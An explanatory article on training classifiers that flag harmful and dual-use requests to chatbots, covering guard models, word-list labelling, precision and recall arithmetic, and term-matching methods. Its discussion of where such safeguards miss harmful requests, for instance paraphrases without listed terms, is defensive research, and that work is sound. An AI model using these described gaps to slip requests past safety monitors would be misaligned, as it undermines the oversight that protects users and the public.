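# Training classifiers for harmful and dual-use requests from word lists and few labels

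## What the classifier must decide, and why labels are scarce

A request classifier is a model that estimates whether a user's request to a language model seeks dangerous help. AI companies run such classifiers alongside their chatbots to catch requests for help with weapons, malware, fraud and similar harms. Like a spam filter, a request classifier learns from examples labeled with the right answer, but developers have few of these for the most dangerous subjects. Many therefore label examples using inexpensive, imperfect rules or models, a practice called weak supervision. Distant supervision is a form of weak supervision that labels each text by matching it against a dictionary, which is a list of names and terms with any known synonyms. Developers treat a match as a sign that the text concerns a harmful subject.

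### From a score to an action

The classifier usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The application's operator decides how to act on it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by researchers at the company Astroware AI and an Indian university, describes a classifier that returns a safe or unsafe verdict, a policy category and a confidence. The operator can then answer the request, refuse it, ask the user to clarify, pass it to a larger model, log it or send it to a human reviewer. Operators can also set different thresholds on the same score, for example for a consumer chatbot and for a research laboratory.

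Developers can run the check before the language model starts, after it has answered, or partway through. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) calls a check on the request alone a pre-model guard. Blocking a request at that point saves the computation needed to answer it. A post-model guard checks the request and the answer together, and the answer can reveal harm that wasn't apparent from the request. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses a monitor that checks the request along with the first tokens (word fragments) of the answer. It also distinguishes a prompt label, which records whether the request is malicious, from an interaction label, which records whether the answer complied with a malicious intent. The same request can therefore have an interaction label of 1 for one language model and 0 for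 another. A dictionary match on a request is evidence only for the prompt label.

Guard models classify requests to a language model, or its answers, as safe or unsafe. Many current ones are themselves language models that write their verdict as text. *TRACE* (2026) lists several, including Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which accepts risk categories that the operator defines, and a series in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Others are smaller and faster. The model in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion parameters and scores a request in a single pass for overall safety, 14 categories of harm, and 11 strategies for jailbreaking (getting round a model's safety training). If the probability of any harm category reaches 0.5, the request is classified as unsafe, even if its overall safety score alone would have classified it as safe.

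### A dangerous subject and a harmful request

The classifier must detect what a user is requesting, but a dictionary detects only the subject. Suppose a developer's dictionary lists veltrane, a notorious poison invented for this example. If a user asks which treaty banned veltrane and how hospitals treat people who have breathed it in, the dictionary finds a match even though the question is harmless. Another user asks what to mix into a neighbour's dog food so that the vet will find nothing. The purpose is plain, but the dictionary misses it because the question contains no listed name.

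This confusion occurs in practice. In August 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. It made this mistake even though it came from a year of specialist work on telling harmful nuclear conversations from harmless ones, not from a word list. Anthropic caught the mistake with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together.

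A dual-use request is one whose answer can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and some of these requests stay ambiguous however carefully one reads them. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone with bad intentions might ask it in the same words. Wybitul argues that the harm depends on who is asking and why, and that users can invent any background they like in the chat. He proposes verifying users' identities and credentials, and opening sensitive categories only to those who pass.

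The HaloGuard researchers are more hopeful about what a classifier can learn from the text itself. They train on pairs of prompts that share topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent or framing, on the theory that a classifier can learn to tell the two apart. The two positions mostly concern different requests. A classifier can learn from wording that reveals the purpose, as in the dog food example. When the wording doesn't reveal it, even a clean label, meaning one that a competent person gave after judging the request itself, reflects a policy about what to tell strangers. Any classifier's measured accuracy on dual-use requests is therefore partly a measure of agreement with that policy.

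### Why clean labels are few

Harmful requests are rare. If the base rate, the share of all requests that are truly harmful, is one in a thousand, a labeller who reads requests at random must read about 100,000 to find 100 harmful ones. At a minute each, that takes close to 1,700 hours. Public evidence on base rates is thin and indirect. Wybitul ran a keyword search over the topics of a million Claude conversations and found that 0.85% of requests were about the biology of pathogens, but that figure counts all requests on the subject, including homework. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which covers a later generation of Anthropic's defences, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, but that figure includes mistaken refusals and leaves out harmful requests that got through. Both figures still suggest that random sampling is a slow way to collect harmful examples.

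Judging the examples is also slow, at least where the danger is technical. Volunteers can judge everyday harms. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, recruited more than 1,500 volunteers to rate Polish texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and received over 25,000 ratings in the first week. They trained on the percentage of raters who chose each category, to keep the information in raters' disagreements. Only 311 of 6,885 texts qualified as crime, even though they came from a pool already filtered towards dangerous content. Volunteers cannot tell whether a question about a laboratory step is coursework or comes from a weapons project that lacks only that step. Anthropic needed the NNSA for such technical judgements. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment, supplied a list of risk indicators and checked the expected labels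 of the test prompts. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), AI providers can find it hard to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

Privacy also makes labels scarce. The most realistic requests are in user logs, which a company cannot simply pass to outside experts. Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to keep some of its knowledge classified, so they worked with synthetic conversations. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic test prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, which leaves about 80 harmless ones in a set of 300. The shortage of labels therefore limits testing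 as well as training, because a classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still, at the usual 95% confidence, wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless conversations.

A good collection of examples is also hazardous, because a file of realistic harmful requests, sorted by experts according to how much an answer would help, would show readers which questions are worth asking. Developers therefore have reason to keep such files small and share them with few people. This argument rests more on reasoning than on documented cases. The closest public evidence is that the NNSA had to prepare its indicator list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to receive it.

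### Two uses of one dictionary

A dictionary is appealing when labels are scarce because it costs little and doesn't require an expert to read each request. Developers can use it in two ways, and its errors cause different problems in each.

The first use of the dictionary is to label training data. The developer runs it over a store of past or synthetic requests, marks the matches as harmful, and trains a classifier on the result. No user is refused an answer at this stage, and the developer can correct the labels before deploying the classifier. The classifier trains on the full text of each matched request, so it may learn signs of harm that the list lacks. But a harmful request without a listed term is labelled harmless, and the classifier may learn to let similar requests through.

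The other use is screening live requests, where a match immediately triggers a refusal, a review or a closer look. A wrong match inconveniences a real user, and a missed request goes straight to the language model. How much each error matters depends on what checks follow the dictionary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. A dictionary could serve as that first stage. Many false alarms would then be tolerable because the second stage can clear them, but misses would not be, because missed requests never reach the second stage.

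### Precision, recall and the base rate

Take an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its dictionary matches 6,000 requests, and 600 of those are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary matches | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| No match | 400 | 993,600 | 994,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 5,400 harmless requests that match the dictionary are false positives, meaning harmless requests labelled or classified as harmful. The 400 harmful requests that don't match are false negatives, meaning harmful requests labelled or classified as harmless. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful (600 out of 6,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of harmful requests that the dictionary flags (600 out of 1,000, or 60%). The base rate is 0.1%.

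A precision of 10% sounds poor, yet a matched request is a hundred times as likely to be harmful as a random one. A labeller who reads only matches finds a harmful request in every ten instead of every thousand. The dictionary's false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags, is also low, at about 0.54%. Precision is low all the same because there are so many harmless requests to be wrong about. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate b,

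precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

On a test set in which half the requests are harmful, the same dictionary still has 60% recall and a 0.54% false positive rate, but its precision rises from 10% to 99%.

The same arithmetic applies to guard models. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven of them on 3,000 random prompts from Polish users and had annotators check every text that any model flagged, using that model's own definition of unsafe. Precision ranged from 7.8% for the smaller Llama Guard 3 to 77.7% for the best version of their own model, which flagged 0.63% of harmless prompts, a slightly higher rate than the invented dictionary's. Its precision is nearly eight times the dictionary's mainly because its targets are common: it correctly flagged about 66 of the 3,000 prompts, or 2.2%, under categories that include swearing. *Baszta* (2026), on a later Polish guard, draws the matching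 lesson from test sets rich in harmful texts. One of its sets is 43.7% harmful and another is entirely harmful, so a guard tested on the second has no harmless text to flag by mistake. A broad detector that scores well on such sets can drop to single-digit precision on real traffic.

Published scores for guard models need the same care. The usual summary is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) for its smaller model over seven benchmarks, with a false positive rate of 4.3% and 9.5% of harmful prompts missed. At those rates, the invented service would catch 905 of its 1,000 harmful requests and flag about 43,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 2%. The false positive rate would probably be lower on real traffic, since some benchmarks include harmless prompts chosen to look risky. Missed harmful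 content was the larger problem on the social media material in *Poly-Guard* (2025), where guard models averaged a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.48, so they missed more than half of the harmful content.

Wróbel and colleagues could not report recall on the Polish prompts because nobody had labelled the texts that every model classified as safe. A developer who uses a word list has the same problem. The developer can read all 6,000 matches, find the 600 harmful ones and calculate the precision exactly. The 400 harmful requests that the list missed are among 994,000 unmatched requests, about one in every 2,500, and we know that recall is 60% only because the example is invented.

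## Building the dictionary and finding its gaps

The harmful requests a dictionary misses depend largely on where its terms came from. Developers take terms from official control lists, from knowledge bases (structured collections of entities with their synonyms and relations), from the words people use online, and from documents that experts have already labelled. Each source has gaps that follow from its original purpose, which was not to sort chat requests.

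### Official control lists

Government lists of dangerous materials are a sensible place to start the dictionary, because they are free and a developer can defend each entry by pointing to a government's judgement. Governments write these lists to regulate who may make, hold or sell the materials. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention determine which chemicals member states must declare and open to inspection. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates export controls, publishes lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment so that licensing officials in different countries check the same shipments. The US select agent list names pathogens and toxins that laboratories must register to hold.

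They cover materials, however, and a request for help is usually about how to do something. Wybitul notes that existing risk frameworks typically categorise organisms or compounds. Before such a framework could govern what a model tells people, experts would have to break each entry into pieces of knowledge, such as how to obtain, grow or purify an organism. He takes some encouragement from the Convention's schedules, which cover precursors (the ingredients) as well as finished compounds. But a precursor is still a named substance, and a question about a purification step may mention only equipment and solvents found in any teaching laboratory. A dictionary that listed those would also match many ordinary chemistry homework questions.

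Some entries also cover whole families of compounds, because chemical schedules can define an entry by a general structure with parts that vary. Suppose an entry covers every compound made by attaching one of 12 side groups at each of three positions on veltrane, the invented poison. That makes 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 compounds. Most will have no everyday name, and chemists can write each systematic name in several ways. String matching works only if someone generates all the names beforehand, whereas software that reads chemical structures could check whether a compound belongs to the family.

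Control lists also change slowly because governments have to agree on additions, so people may use a new compound or nickname long before any list includes it. Other entries match harmless questions. Trade controls cover industrial chemicals with large lawful markets, and the select agent list includes diseases of livestock and crops, so manufacturers and farmers will ask about them for ordinary reasons.

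### Scientific knowledge bases

Knowledge bases supply many of the synonyms that control lists lack. Hettne, Stierum and colleagues (2009), in *A dictionary to identify small molecules and drugs in free text*, measured how much of the chemistry in real text such sources cover. They combined seven, including MeSH, the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles, and DrugBank, which describes drugs and their targets in the body. The result had about 1.7 million terms for some 279,000 substances. They tested it on 100 abstracts of biomedical papers in which annotators had marked 1,206 chemical names. It found 40% of the names, and 67% of its matches were correct. Recall varied greatly by type of name:

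| Type of name | Occurrences | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday names | 414 | 80% |
| Sum formulas | 49 | 29% |
| Abbreviations | 161 | 22% |
| Systematic names | 391 | 21% |
| Family names | 99 | 19% |
| Fragments of names | 92 | 4% |

A dictionary like this would do fairly well with users who call a substance by its everyday name and badly with those who abbreviate it or write out its structure. To find out why the dictionary missed names, Hettne and colleagues examined 25 misses of each type except fragments. Of these 125 names, 87 were not in the dictionary, including 24 of the 25 family names and 24 of the 25 systematic names. Another 25 were in the dictionary, but a rule meant to prevent false matches had discarded them.

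Under that rule, the software kept a short or ambiguous name only if the same text contained another synonym of the substance or a distinctive word from one of its longer names. "BAP", for instance, is short for two different chemicals and for the British Association of Psychotherapists. Abstracts often spell out their abbreviations, so names in them can pass this test. A one-sentence request is often too short to include a second clue, so the rule would probably discard more true matches there.

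The ambiguity rule was the last of several clean-up stages. These are the results after each one:

| Stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw combined dictionary | 20% | 47% |
| After automatic filtering of terms | 39% | 46% |
| After a manual check of frequent terms | 55% | 46% |
| After the rule for ambiguous names | 67% | 40% |

The automatic filters removed entries such as single characters, names with a dosage attached and names containing "unspecified". For the manual check, Hettne and colleagues ran each source dictionary over 100,000 random abstracts, read its 500 most frequent matches, and removed general English words such as "access". They removed only 258 terms across all the dictionaries, but precision rose by 16 percentage points and recall stayed at 46%. This short check helped so much because a few common words produce a large share of the false matches.

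Adding more names helped much less. When Hettne and colleagues included PubChem, a very large database with little manual checking, recall reached 49% at a precision of 51%, which they considered the highest recall a pure dictionary could achieve on this task. Once they applied the ambiguity rule, the dictionary with PubChem did worse on both measures than the one without it, perhaps because the extra names created more ambiguity. *Recognition of chemical entities* describes an even larger pool of 25,795,580 unique terms, but still uses a separate dictionary for family names, taken from the parent categories in a chemical ontology. This second dictionary helps find mentions of a family but not of its unlisted members.

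Careful human selection doesn't close the gap either. In *Automatic vs. manual curation of a multi-source chemical dictionary*, Hettne, Williams and colleagues (2010) compared their automatically built dictionary with one that chemists had checked by hand. The checked dictionary had about 80,000 names and a recall of 19%, according to R&D World's *Digging for Data with Chemlist and ChemSpider*.

The matching method also matters. Chemical names are full of commas, hyphens and brackets, and when Hettne and colleagues used software that split words at punctuation, precision fell from 67% to 42% with no gain in recall. *Automatic Extraction of Medication Mentions from Tweets* reports that short drug names often turned up inside longer ones, so the team required matches to respect word boundaries and searched for the longest names first.

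For comparison, Hettne and colleagues tested OSCAR3, which combines a dictionary with a statistical model of what chemical names look like. It found 82% of the names in the same abstracts, including 84% of the family names, with 45% precision. A model that learns patterns can recognise names missing from the dictionary, which is a reason to use the dictionary to label training data as well as to screen requests.

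### The words people use

Knowledge bases mostly record names that have appeared in print, but users also write nicknames, brand names and misspellings. Lavertu and Altman built RedMed, a drug lexicon for social media, to try to cover these. According to *Using GPT-3 to Build a Lexicon of Drugs of Abuse Synonyms*, RedMed starts from drug names in DrugBank and adds known alternatives such as brand names. It also adds candidates from a word embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. A candidate then needs some sign that it refers to the drug, such as differing from a known name by only one or two letters, sounding like one, matching the marking on a pill, or appearing in web search results or a slang dictionary.

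The check is necessary because an embedding model groups words by context, and different drugs often appear in the same contexts. Even the known names in RedMed needed pruning, because many of the longer ones were phrases such as "started taking" followed by the drug's name, which can't catch anything that the name alone would miss. A spelling variant can match only if it is already on the list. Training a classifier on misspelled text is another way to deal with variants.

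The choice of website also affects which words a developer finds. The review *The Use of Natural Language Processing Methods in Reddit* cites a comparison in which Reddit was a better source of new opioid synonyms than Twitter. A developer who gathers slang from one community may therefore miss terms used in another.

Asking people to think of terms is less reliable than it seems. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, for keywords that would pick out posts about Obamacare, the US health law, from 10,000 posts containing the word "healthcare". The participants, who could look at a sample of the posts, came up with a median of eight words each. Together they produced 149 different words, 66% of which were each suggested by only one person. In a second test,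 about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the median was seven words, and 59% were each suggested by only one person. No two people produced the same list.

Almost all the words were clearly relevant once someone had suggested them. King and colleagues conclude that people are poor at recalling keywords but good at recognising them. They cite psychological experiments in which seeing several items from a set makes the rest harder to recall. The participants weren't specialists in a technical field, and an expert on pathogens would surely list more than eight terms. But the expert would face the same difficulty, and two experts' lists may overlap less than the experts expect.

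The differences between lists also affected the analysis. When King and colleagues collected posts using each person's Boston keywords, the average sentiment ranged from strongly negative to fairly positive, because the lists matched different parts of the conversation. A request classifier trained on matches from one expert's list would have a similar bias.

As a remedy, King and colleagues propose letting software suggest words and people choose among them. The user starts with a reference set of texts known to be about the subject and a larger search set that may contain more. Classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart. The search-set texts that they misclassify as reference texts are likely to be about the subject too. The software groups these texts and ranks the words that distinguish them from the rest of the search set. A word counts as a sign of the subject if it appears in a larger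 share of the grouped texts than of the others, such as 5 of 10 (50%) compared with 15 of 50 (30%). The user reads the ranked words, picks the good ones and repeats the process.

In a test on the Boston posts without human input, the software suggested "fbi", "victim" and "prayforboston", among other words. But it put the bombers' surname among the words that suggest a post is about something else. Someone who reads both rankings will notice such an error immediately, which is a good reason to have a person review them.

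### Extracting terms from expert-selected papers

If experts have already sorted some documents, a developer can extract terms from them. The most fully documented example for dangerous biology is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They aimed to remove dangerous material from a language model's training text so that the model never learns it. They filtered documents, not requests, but built their word list much as a developer of a request classifier would.

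The dictionary was built from 15,231 papers that experts had selected as containing "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what a biological weapons project would need. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each paper and extracted scientific terms unlikely to appear in ordinary text. It was instructed to leave out words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. The same model then judged whether each term, taken on its own, was relevant to biological risk.

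O'Brien and colleagues filtered the remaining terms by a ratio comparing how often each appeared in the proxy papers and in papers on general biology. They tried several cut-offs on a validation set and chose 0.4. They define the ratio as the percentage of proxy papers containing the term divided by the number of general papers containing it. They say that proxy papers therefore account for at least 40% of each surviving term's occurrences, which doesn't match the definition. If a term appears in 40 proxy papers and 100 general ones, dividing the counts gives 0.4, but the proxy papers' share is 40 out of 140, or 29%. Anyone who copies the method has to decide which version to use.

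The test is lenient even if 40% means a share of occurrences. The full collection contains 24,453 proxy papers and 66,360 general ones, so a term with a 40% share is only about 1.8 times as common in a proxy paper as in a general one. The final blocklist had 6,178 terms. A published random sample of 100 includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and the brand name of a DNA extraction kit, all of which would appear in many ordinary biology documents. To limit false matches, the filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two listed terms.

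On held-out test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web documents labelled by Llama, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. The added documents all came from those the blocklist had already flagged, so each harmless one counted as a false positive and each harmful one as a hit. The published figures are consistent with this, since they imply that the list flagged all of the roughly 7,700 added documents. The lower precision therefore does not measure how the list performs on the open web, and the added documents could not reveal any harmful web document that the list had missed.

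The blocklist flagged 8.4% of about 410 million web documents in the main training set, many more than were dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a second-stage classifier to review the matches. They used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that reads a text and returns a probability, and trained it on 198,184 documents. These included the expert-selected papers, versions of them rewritten by a language model as lectures, articles and exams, and web documents labelled by Llama. They included the rewritten versions because a classifier trained only on papers might fail on other kinds of text.

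The effect of this second stage depended on its threshold. In the final phase of training, which used more scientific text, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents. With a very cautious threshold of about 0.01, the classifier cleared nearly half of these, lowering the share removed to 5.0%. A threshold of 0.5 lowered it to 2.0%. In the main training set, the same 0.5 threshold lowered the share removed from 8.4% to 0.9%. If the classifier was roughly right at 0.5, only about one in nine blocklist matches in the main training set was about the target subject, which is close to the 10% precision of the invented dictionary.

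The filters still worked. On a version of the multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge that is harder to answer by guesswork, a model trained on unfiltered text got 43% right. A model trained with the blocklist alone got 35%, and one that also used the classifier in the final phase got 34%. Random guessing would give 25%. Average scores on general tests hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much, because a training set of hundreds of millions of documents can lose many harmless ones without much damage. Users would soon complain, however, if a service refused a similar share of their harmless questions.

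They didn't measure precision or recall on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but they read a few of the removed documents. Both stages had rejected, for example, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19 and a news report on oil prices during the pandemic. Most of the removed documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, looked like false positives. That is a bad sign for request screening, because StackExchange posts resemble chat requests more closely than scientific papers do.

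### From long papers to short requests

The 98% recall on papers shows that the list covers the vocabulary of this literature, but not how many harmful requests it would catch, particularly from users who have never read that literature. The test papers were new to the blocklist, but they came from the same expert-selected collection as the papers that supplied its terms. In the test without web documents, about three quarters of the harmful documents were rewritten versions of these papers, and the instructions for turning papers into articles and lectures required the language model to keep all the technical terms.

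Hettne and colleagues describe a more extreme case. In 2005, Zimmermann and colleagues reported 99% recall for a chemical dictionary after filling the test texts with compounds picked at random from that dictionary, and warned that the result was artificial. When Hettne and colleagues tested a much larger dictionary on names that other people had marked in real abstracts, recall was 40%.

Length inflates recall as well. A paper mentions its subject dozens of times, and the blocklist needs only two of its terms to appear. Suppose that each mention of a relevant concept has an 11% chance of using a listed term, independently of the other mentions. With q for this chance and n for the number of mentions, the probability of at least two listed terms is

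1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

A paper with 50 mentions would match 98% of the time. A request with three mentions would match 3% of the time, or 30% if the developer required one matching term instead of two. These numbers are invented, and real mentions aren't independent, because a writer who uses one technical term tends to use others. But the example shows that a list can miss nearly nine mentions in ten and still have almost perfect recall on long documents.

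Developers can check whether the list's recall on full papers depends on the papers' length, and they don't need any dangerous material to do it. They can run the list on titles or single sentences from the test papers, or on questions that people write about the same subject in their own words. If recall drops sharply on these shorter texts, the result on full papers depended on their length.

### How strict to make the list

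A longer list usually catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Meng and Zhang (2025) measured this in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* with three increasingly strict lists. L1 is a short list of unambiguous terms, L2 is a list of biosafety terms chosen by people, and L3 combines all the curated lists. They used the lists to filter CORD-19, a collection of research articles about coronaviruses, and to screen 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts.

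| List | CORD-19 articles removed | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.46% | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 93% |
| L2 | 20.87% | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 90% |
| L3 | 70.40% | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 63% |

Moving from L1 to L2 blocked five more harmful prompts and one more safe prompt. Moving from L2 to L3 blocked four more harmful prompts and 11 more safe ones. L3 kept the false matches of every list merged into it, as usually happens when a developer merges lists without pruning them again.

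The test set was small. L2 blocked 18 of 30 harmful prompts, which is compatible with a true recall of 41% to 77% at 95% confidence, so the difference in recall between L2 and L3 is uncertain. The jump from 2 to 13 blocked safe prompts is much clearer. The screen also blocked near matches in spelling, so these results aren't for exact matching alone. Removal rates would be far lower on general text than on CORD-19, since a list of virus terms will match articles about viruses.

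At these rates, moving from L2 to L3 on the invented service with 1,000,000 requests would catch about 133 more of the 1,000 harmful requests but flag about 366,000 more harmless ones, or some 2,750 for each extra catch. Everyday traffic probably contains fewer biology questions than a biosecurity test set, so the move would add fewer false flags in practice.

### Choosing and pruning terms

Before collecting any terms, the developer should set aside test requests that have clean labels and were written by people who won't work on the list. Taking terms from these requests would make the list look better than it is. The 2005 test of the chemical dictionary had a similar flaw, because the researchers put names from the dictionary into the test texts.

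The developer should next collect candidate terms from every source and record where each came from. Several experts should write their lists separately before they compare them. Software such as that of King and colleagues can then suggest further terms for the experts to accept or reject. For each subject, the developer should also note what the list cannot cover, such as methods with no distinctive vocabulary and families with too many members to name. A longer list won't fill those gaps, so the developer will have to find examples of them in some other way.

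The developer then runs all the candidate terms over a large sample of ordinary requests, which don't need labels, and sorts the terms by number of matches. People read the most frequent ones and remove or restrict those with a common harmless meaning. Hettne and colleagues checked the 500 most frequent terms from each dictionary. *The SIDER database of drugs and side effects* describes a similar check of every name that occurred at least 100 times. Rare terms can be checked later, because a bad term that seldom matches causes few errors.

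For each remaining frequent term, it helps to count the requests that match only that term. Suppose the invented dictionary includes "blue kettle", a nickname for veltrane that is also a brand of tea. Of the 6,000 matching requests, 2,700 match only this term, and nine of those are harmful. Removing the term would leave 3,300 matches, 591 of them harmful. Precision would rise from 10% to 17.9%, and recall would fall from 60% to 59.1%.

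Restricting the term may be better than removing it. The developer could count "blue kettle" only when the request also contains a word such as "poison" or "dose". If this kept 120 of the term's 2,700 matches, including seven of the nine harmful ones, the dictionary would have 3,420 matches, 598 of them harmful. Precision would be 17.5% and recall 59.8%. The supporting words should come from real requests, because words that work in scientific abstracts may never appear in a one-sentence request.

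New terms need the same test. A candidate might match 500 requests, 45 of them harmful, for a respectable-looking precision of 9%. If the dictionary already catches 40 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones, the new term adds five harmful requests and 435 harmless ones, a precision of only 1.1%. Whether the five extra catches are worth it depends on how the developer uses the list, since reviewing 440 more training examples takes an afternoon, while refusing 435 users does serious harm.

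Reading a sample of a term's matches gives a rough estimate of its precision, but a small sample can mislead when harmful requests are rare. If 2% of a term's matches are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 of them has a 36% chance of finding none. The term could still be useful. If 0.1% of all requests are harmful, its matches are 20 times as likely to be harmful as a request picked at random. The developer should therefore read more matches before deleting terms that experts consider dangerous.

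Finally, the developer tests the pruned list on the requests set aside at the start and sorts the misses by cause. The developer adds missing synonyms to the search for terms and passes methods and unnamed substances to the people collecting examples by hand. The developer has to repeat the whole process regularly because the vocabulary changes. King and colleagues recall that many people followed the news from Boston through the hashtag #BostonBombings, until local users switched to #BostonStrong and those outside the city to #PrayForBoston. Searches for the original tag then missed much of the conversation.

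## Turning matches into training labels

Once the dictionary is pruned, the developer can use it to label training data. Matching is simple, although the settings affect which requests match. It is harder to decide what label to give a request that matches, or one that doesn't.

### How a program finds listed terms

The program first normalises each request, so that different ways of typing the same words become identical. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) looked for duplicate requests by converting characters to a standard Unicode form called NFKC, changing capitals to lower case and reducing each run of spaces to one. NFKC replaces special versions of characters, such as full-width letters, with the ordinary ones. The developer has to normalise the dictionary in the same way, because a listed name with a capital letter will never match lower-case text.

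Normalising also discards information. Converting text to lower case makes the abbreviation "US" identical to the word "us", and removing punctuation can garble chemical names. It is therefore best to match on a normalised copy and keep the original request for training.

Next, the program has to detect where words begin and end. If the list contains "star", a search for those four letters will also match "start", "mustard" and "custard". Requiring a word boundary on each side removes these matches but also misses "stars", so the developer must list the plural or have the program strip word endings.

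Even a whole-word match can produce the wrong label. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) discusses a rule that marks a product review as positive if it contains "star" or "stars". The rule labels "five stars" correctly but also marks "one star" as positive. Better matching software wouldn't fix this, since the review does contain the word.

For terms of several words, the program usually looks for the longest match. It moves through the text word by word, checks which listed phrases begin at the current word, takes the longest one and continues after it. This lets the developer list harmless phrases as exceptions. If the developer lists "blue kettle tea" as harmless, the question "Where can I buy Blue Kettle tea?" matches that longer phrase, and the program doesn't report "blue kettle" as a nickname for veltrane. However, "tea from Blue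 Kettle" still counts as a match for the poison.

Approximate matching also accepts words that are close to a listed term. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. The program starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and fills in the rest with

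d(i, j) = min( d(i − 1, j) + 1, d(i, j − 1) + 1, d(i − 1, j − 1) + c ),

where c is 0 if the two current letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. "Tabel" is at distance 2 from "table", because the basic measure has no operation for swapping neighbouring letters. Some variants count a swap as one edit.

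Short terms also cause false matches when edits are allowed. With one edit, "star" matches "stay", "stair", "scar", "soar" and "tar". "Thermometer" matches almost nothing except its plural, because long English words are rarely one letter apart. A sensible rule is to require exact matches for short terms and allow one or two edits only for long ones.

Whatever the settings, the program should record which term matched and where, so that the developer can trace a batch of bad labels to the term that caused it.

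### Distant supervision

Mintz, Bills and colleagues gave this way of labelling its name in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (2009). *Some Annotated References in Relation to Knowledge-based Artificial Intelligence* traces the practice back to a 1999 paper by Craven and Kumlien, who extracted facts from biological texts and called their method weak supervision.

Mintz and colleagues wanted a program to extract facts from text, such as where a person was born or which country contains a city. Earlier systems learned from hand-labelled sentences, and the standard collections held only about 17,000 labelled facts. Mintz and colleagues instead took 1.8 million facts of 102 kinds from Freebase, a public knowledge base, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that mentioned both entities in a fact. Each sentence became a training example for that kind of fact without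 anyone having to read it.

The method assumes that a sentence mentioning both entities in a recorded fact probably expresses that fact. Freebase might record that Virginia contains Richmond and that France contains Nantes. The classifier can then learn a useful pattern from the phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia", but not from a sentence about how Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France, which gets the same label. Mintz and colleagues relied on the quantity of data to outweigh the unhelpful examples. They also pooled all the sentences that mentioned the same pair, so that several weak clues could combine into strong evidence.

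The trained classifier extracted 10,000 facts with a precision of 67.6%. Precision varied a lot between kinds of fact. People checked a sample of the 1,000 most confident results for each kind and judged 91% of birthplaces correct, but only 46% of film directors. A sentence that names a person and a film may be about the film's writer or producer rather than its director.

The method's assumption is less reliable for requests. Freebase recorded the fact, and the only doubt was whether a particular sentence expressed it. A dictionary records that veltrane is dangerous, but that is no evidence of what a user wants to do with it. Pooling also helps less, because a request usually arrives once and the developer has to label it on its own, whereas Mintz and colleagues could combine ten sentences about one film and its director.

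### Labelling functions

Developers often have more than one clue to what a request is about. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed writing each clue as a labelling function, a short program that returns 1 for one class, −1 for the other, or 0 to abstain. The resulting labels are called weak labels because the functions may be wrong. Ratner and colleagues released Snorkel, software for working with such functions, and researchers still build on the idea. *DALL* (2026), for example, combines it with large language models.

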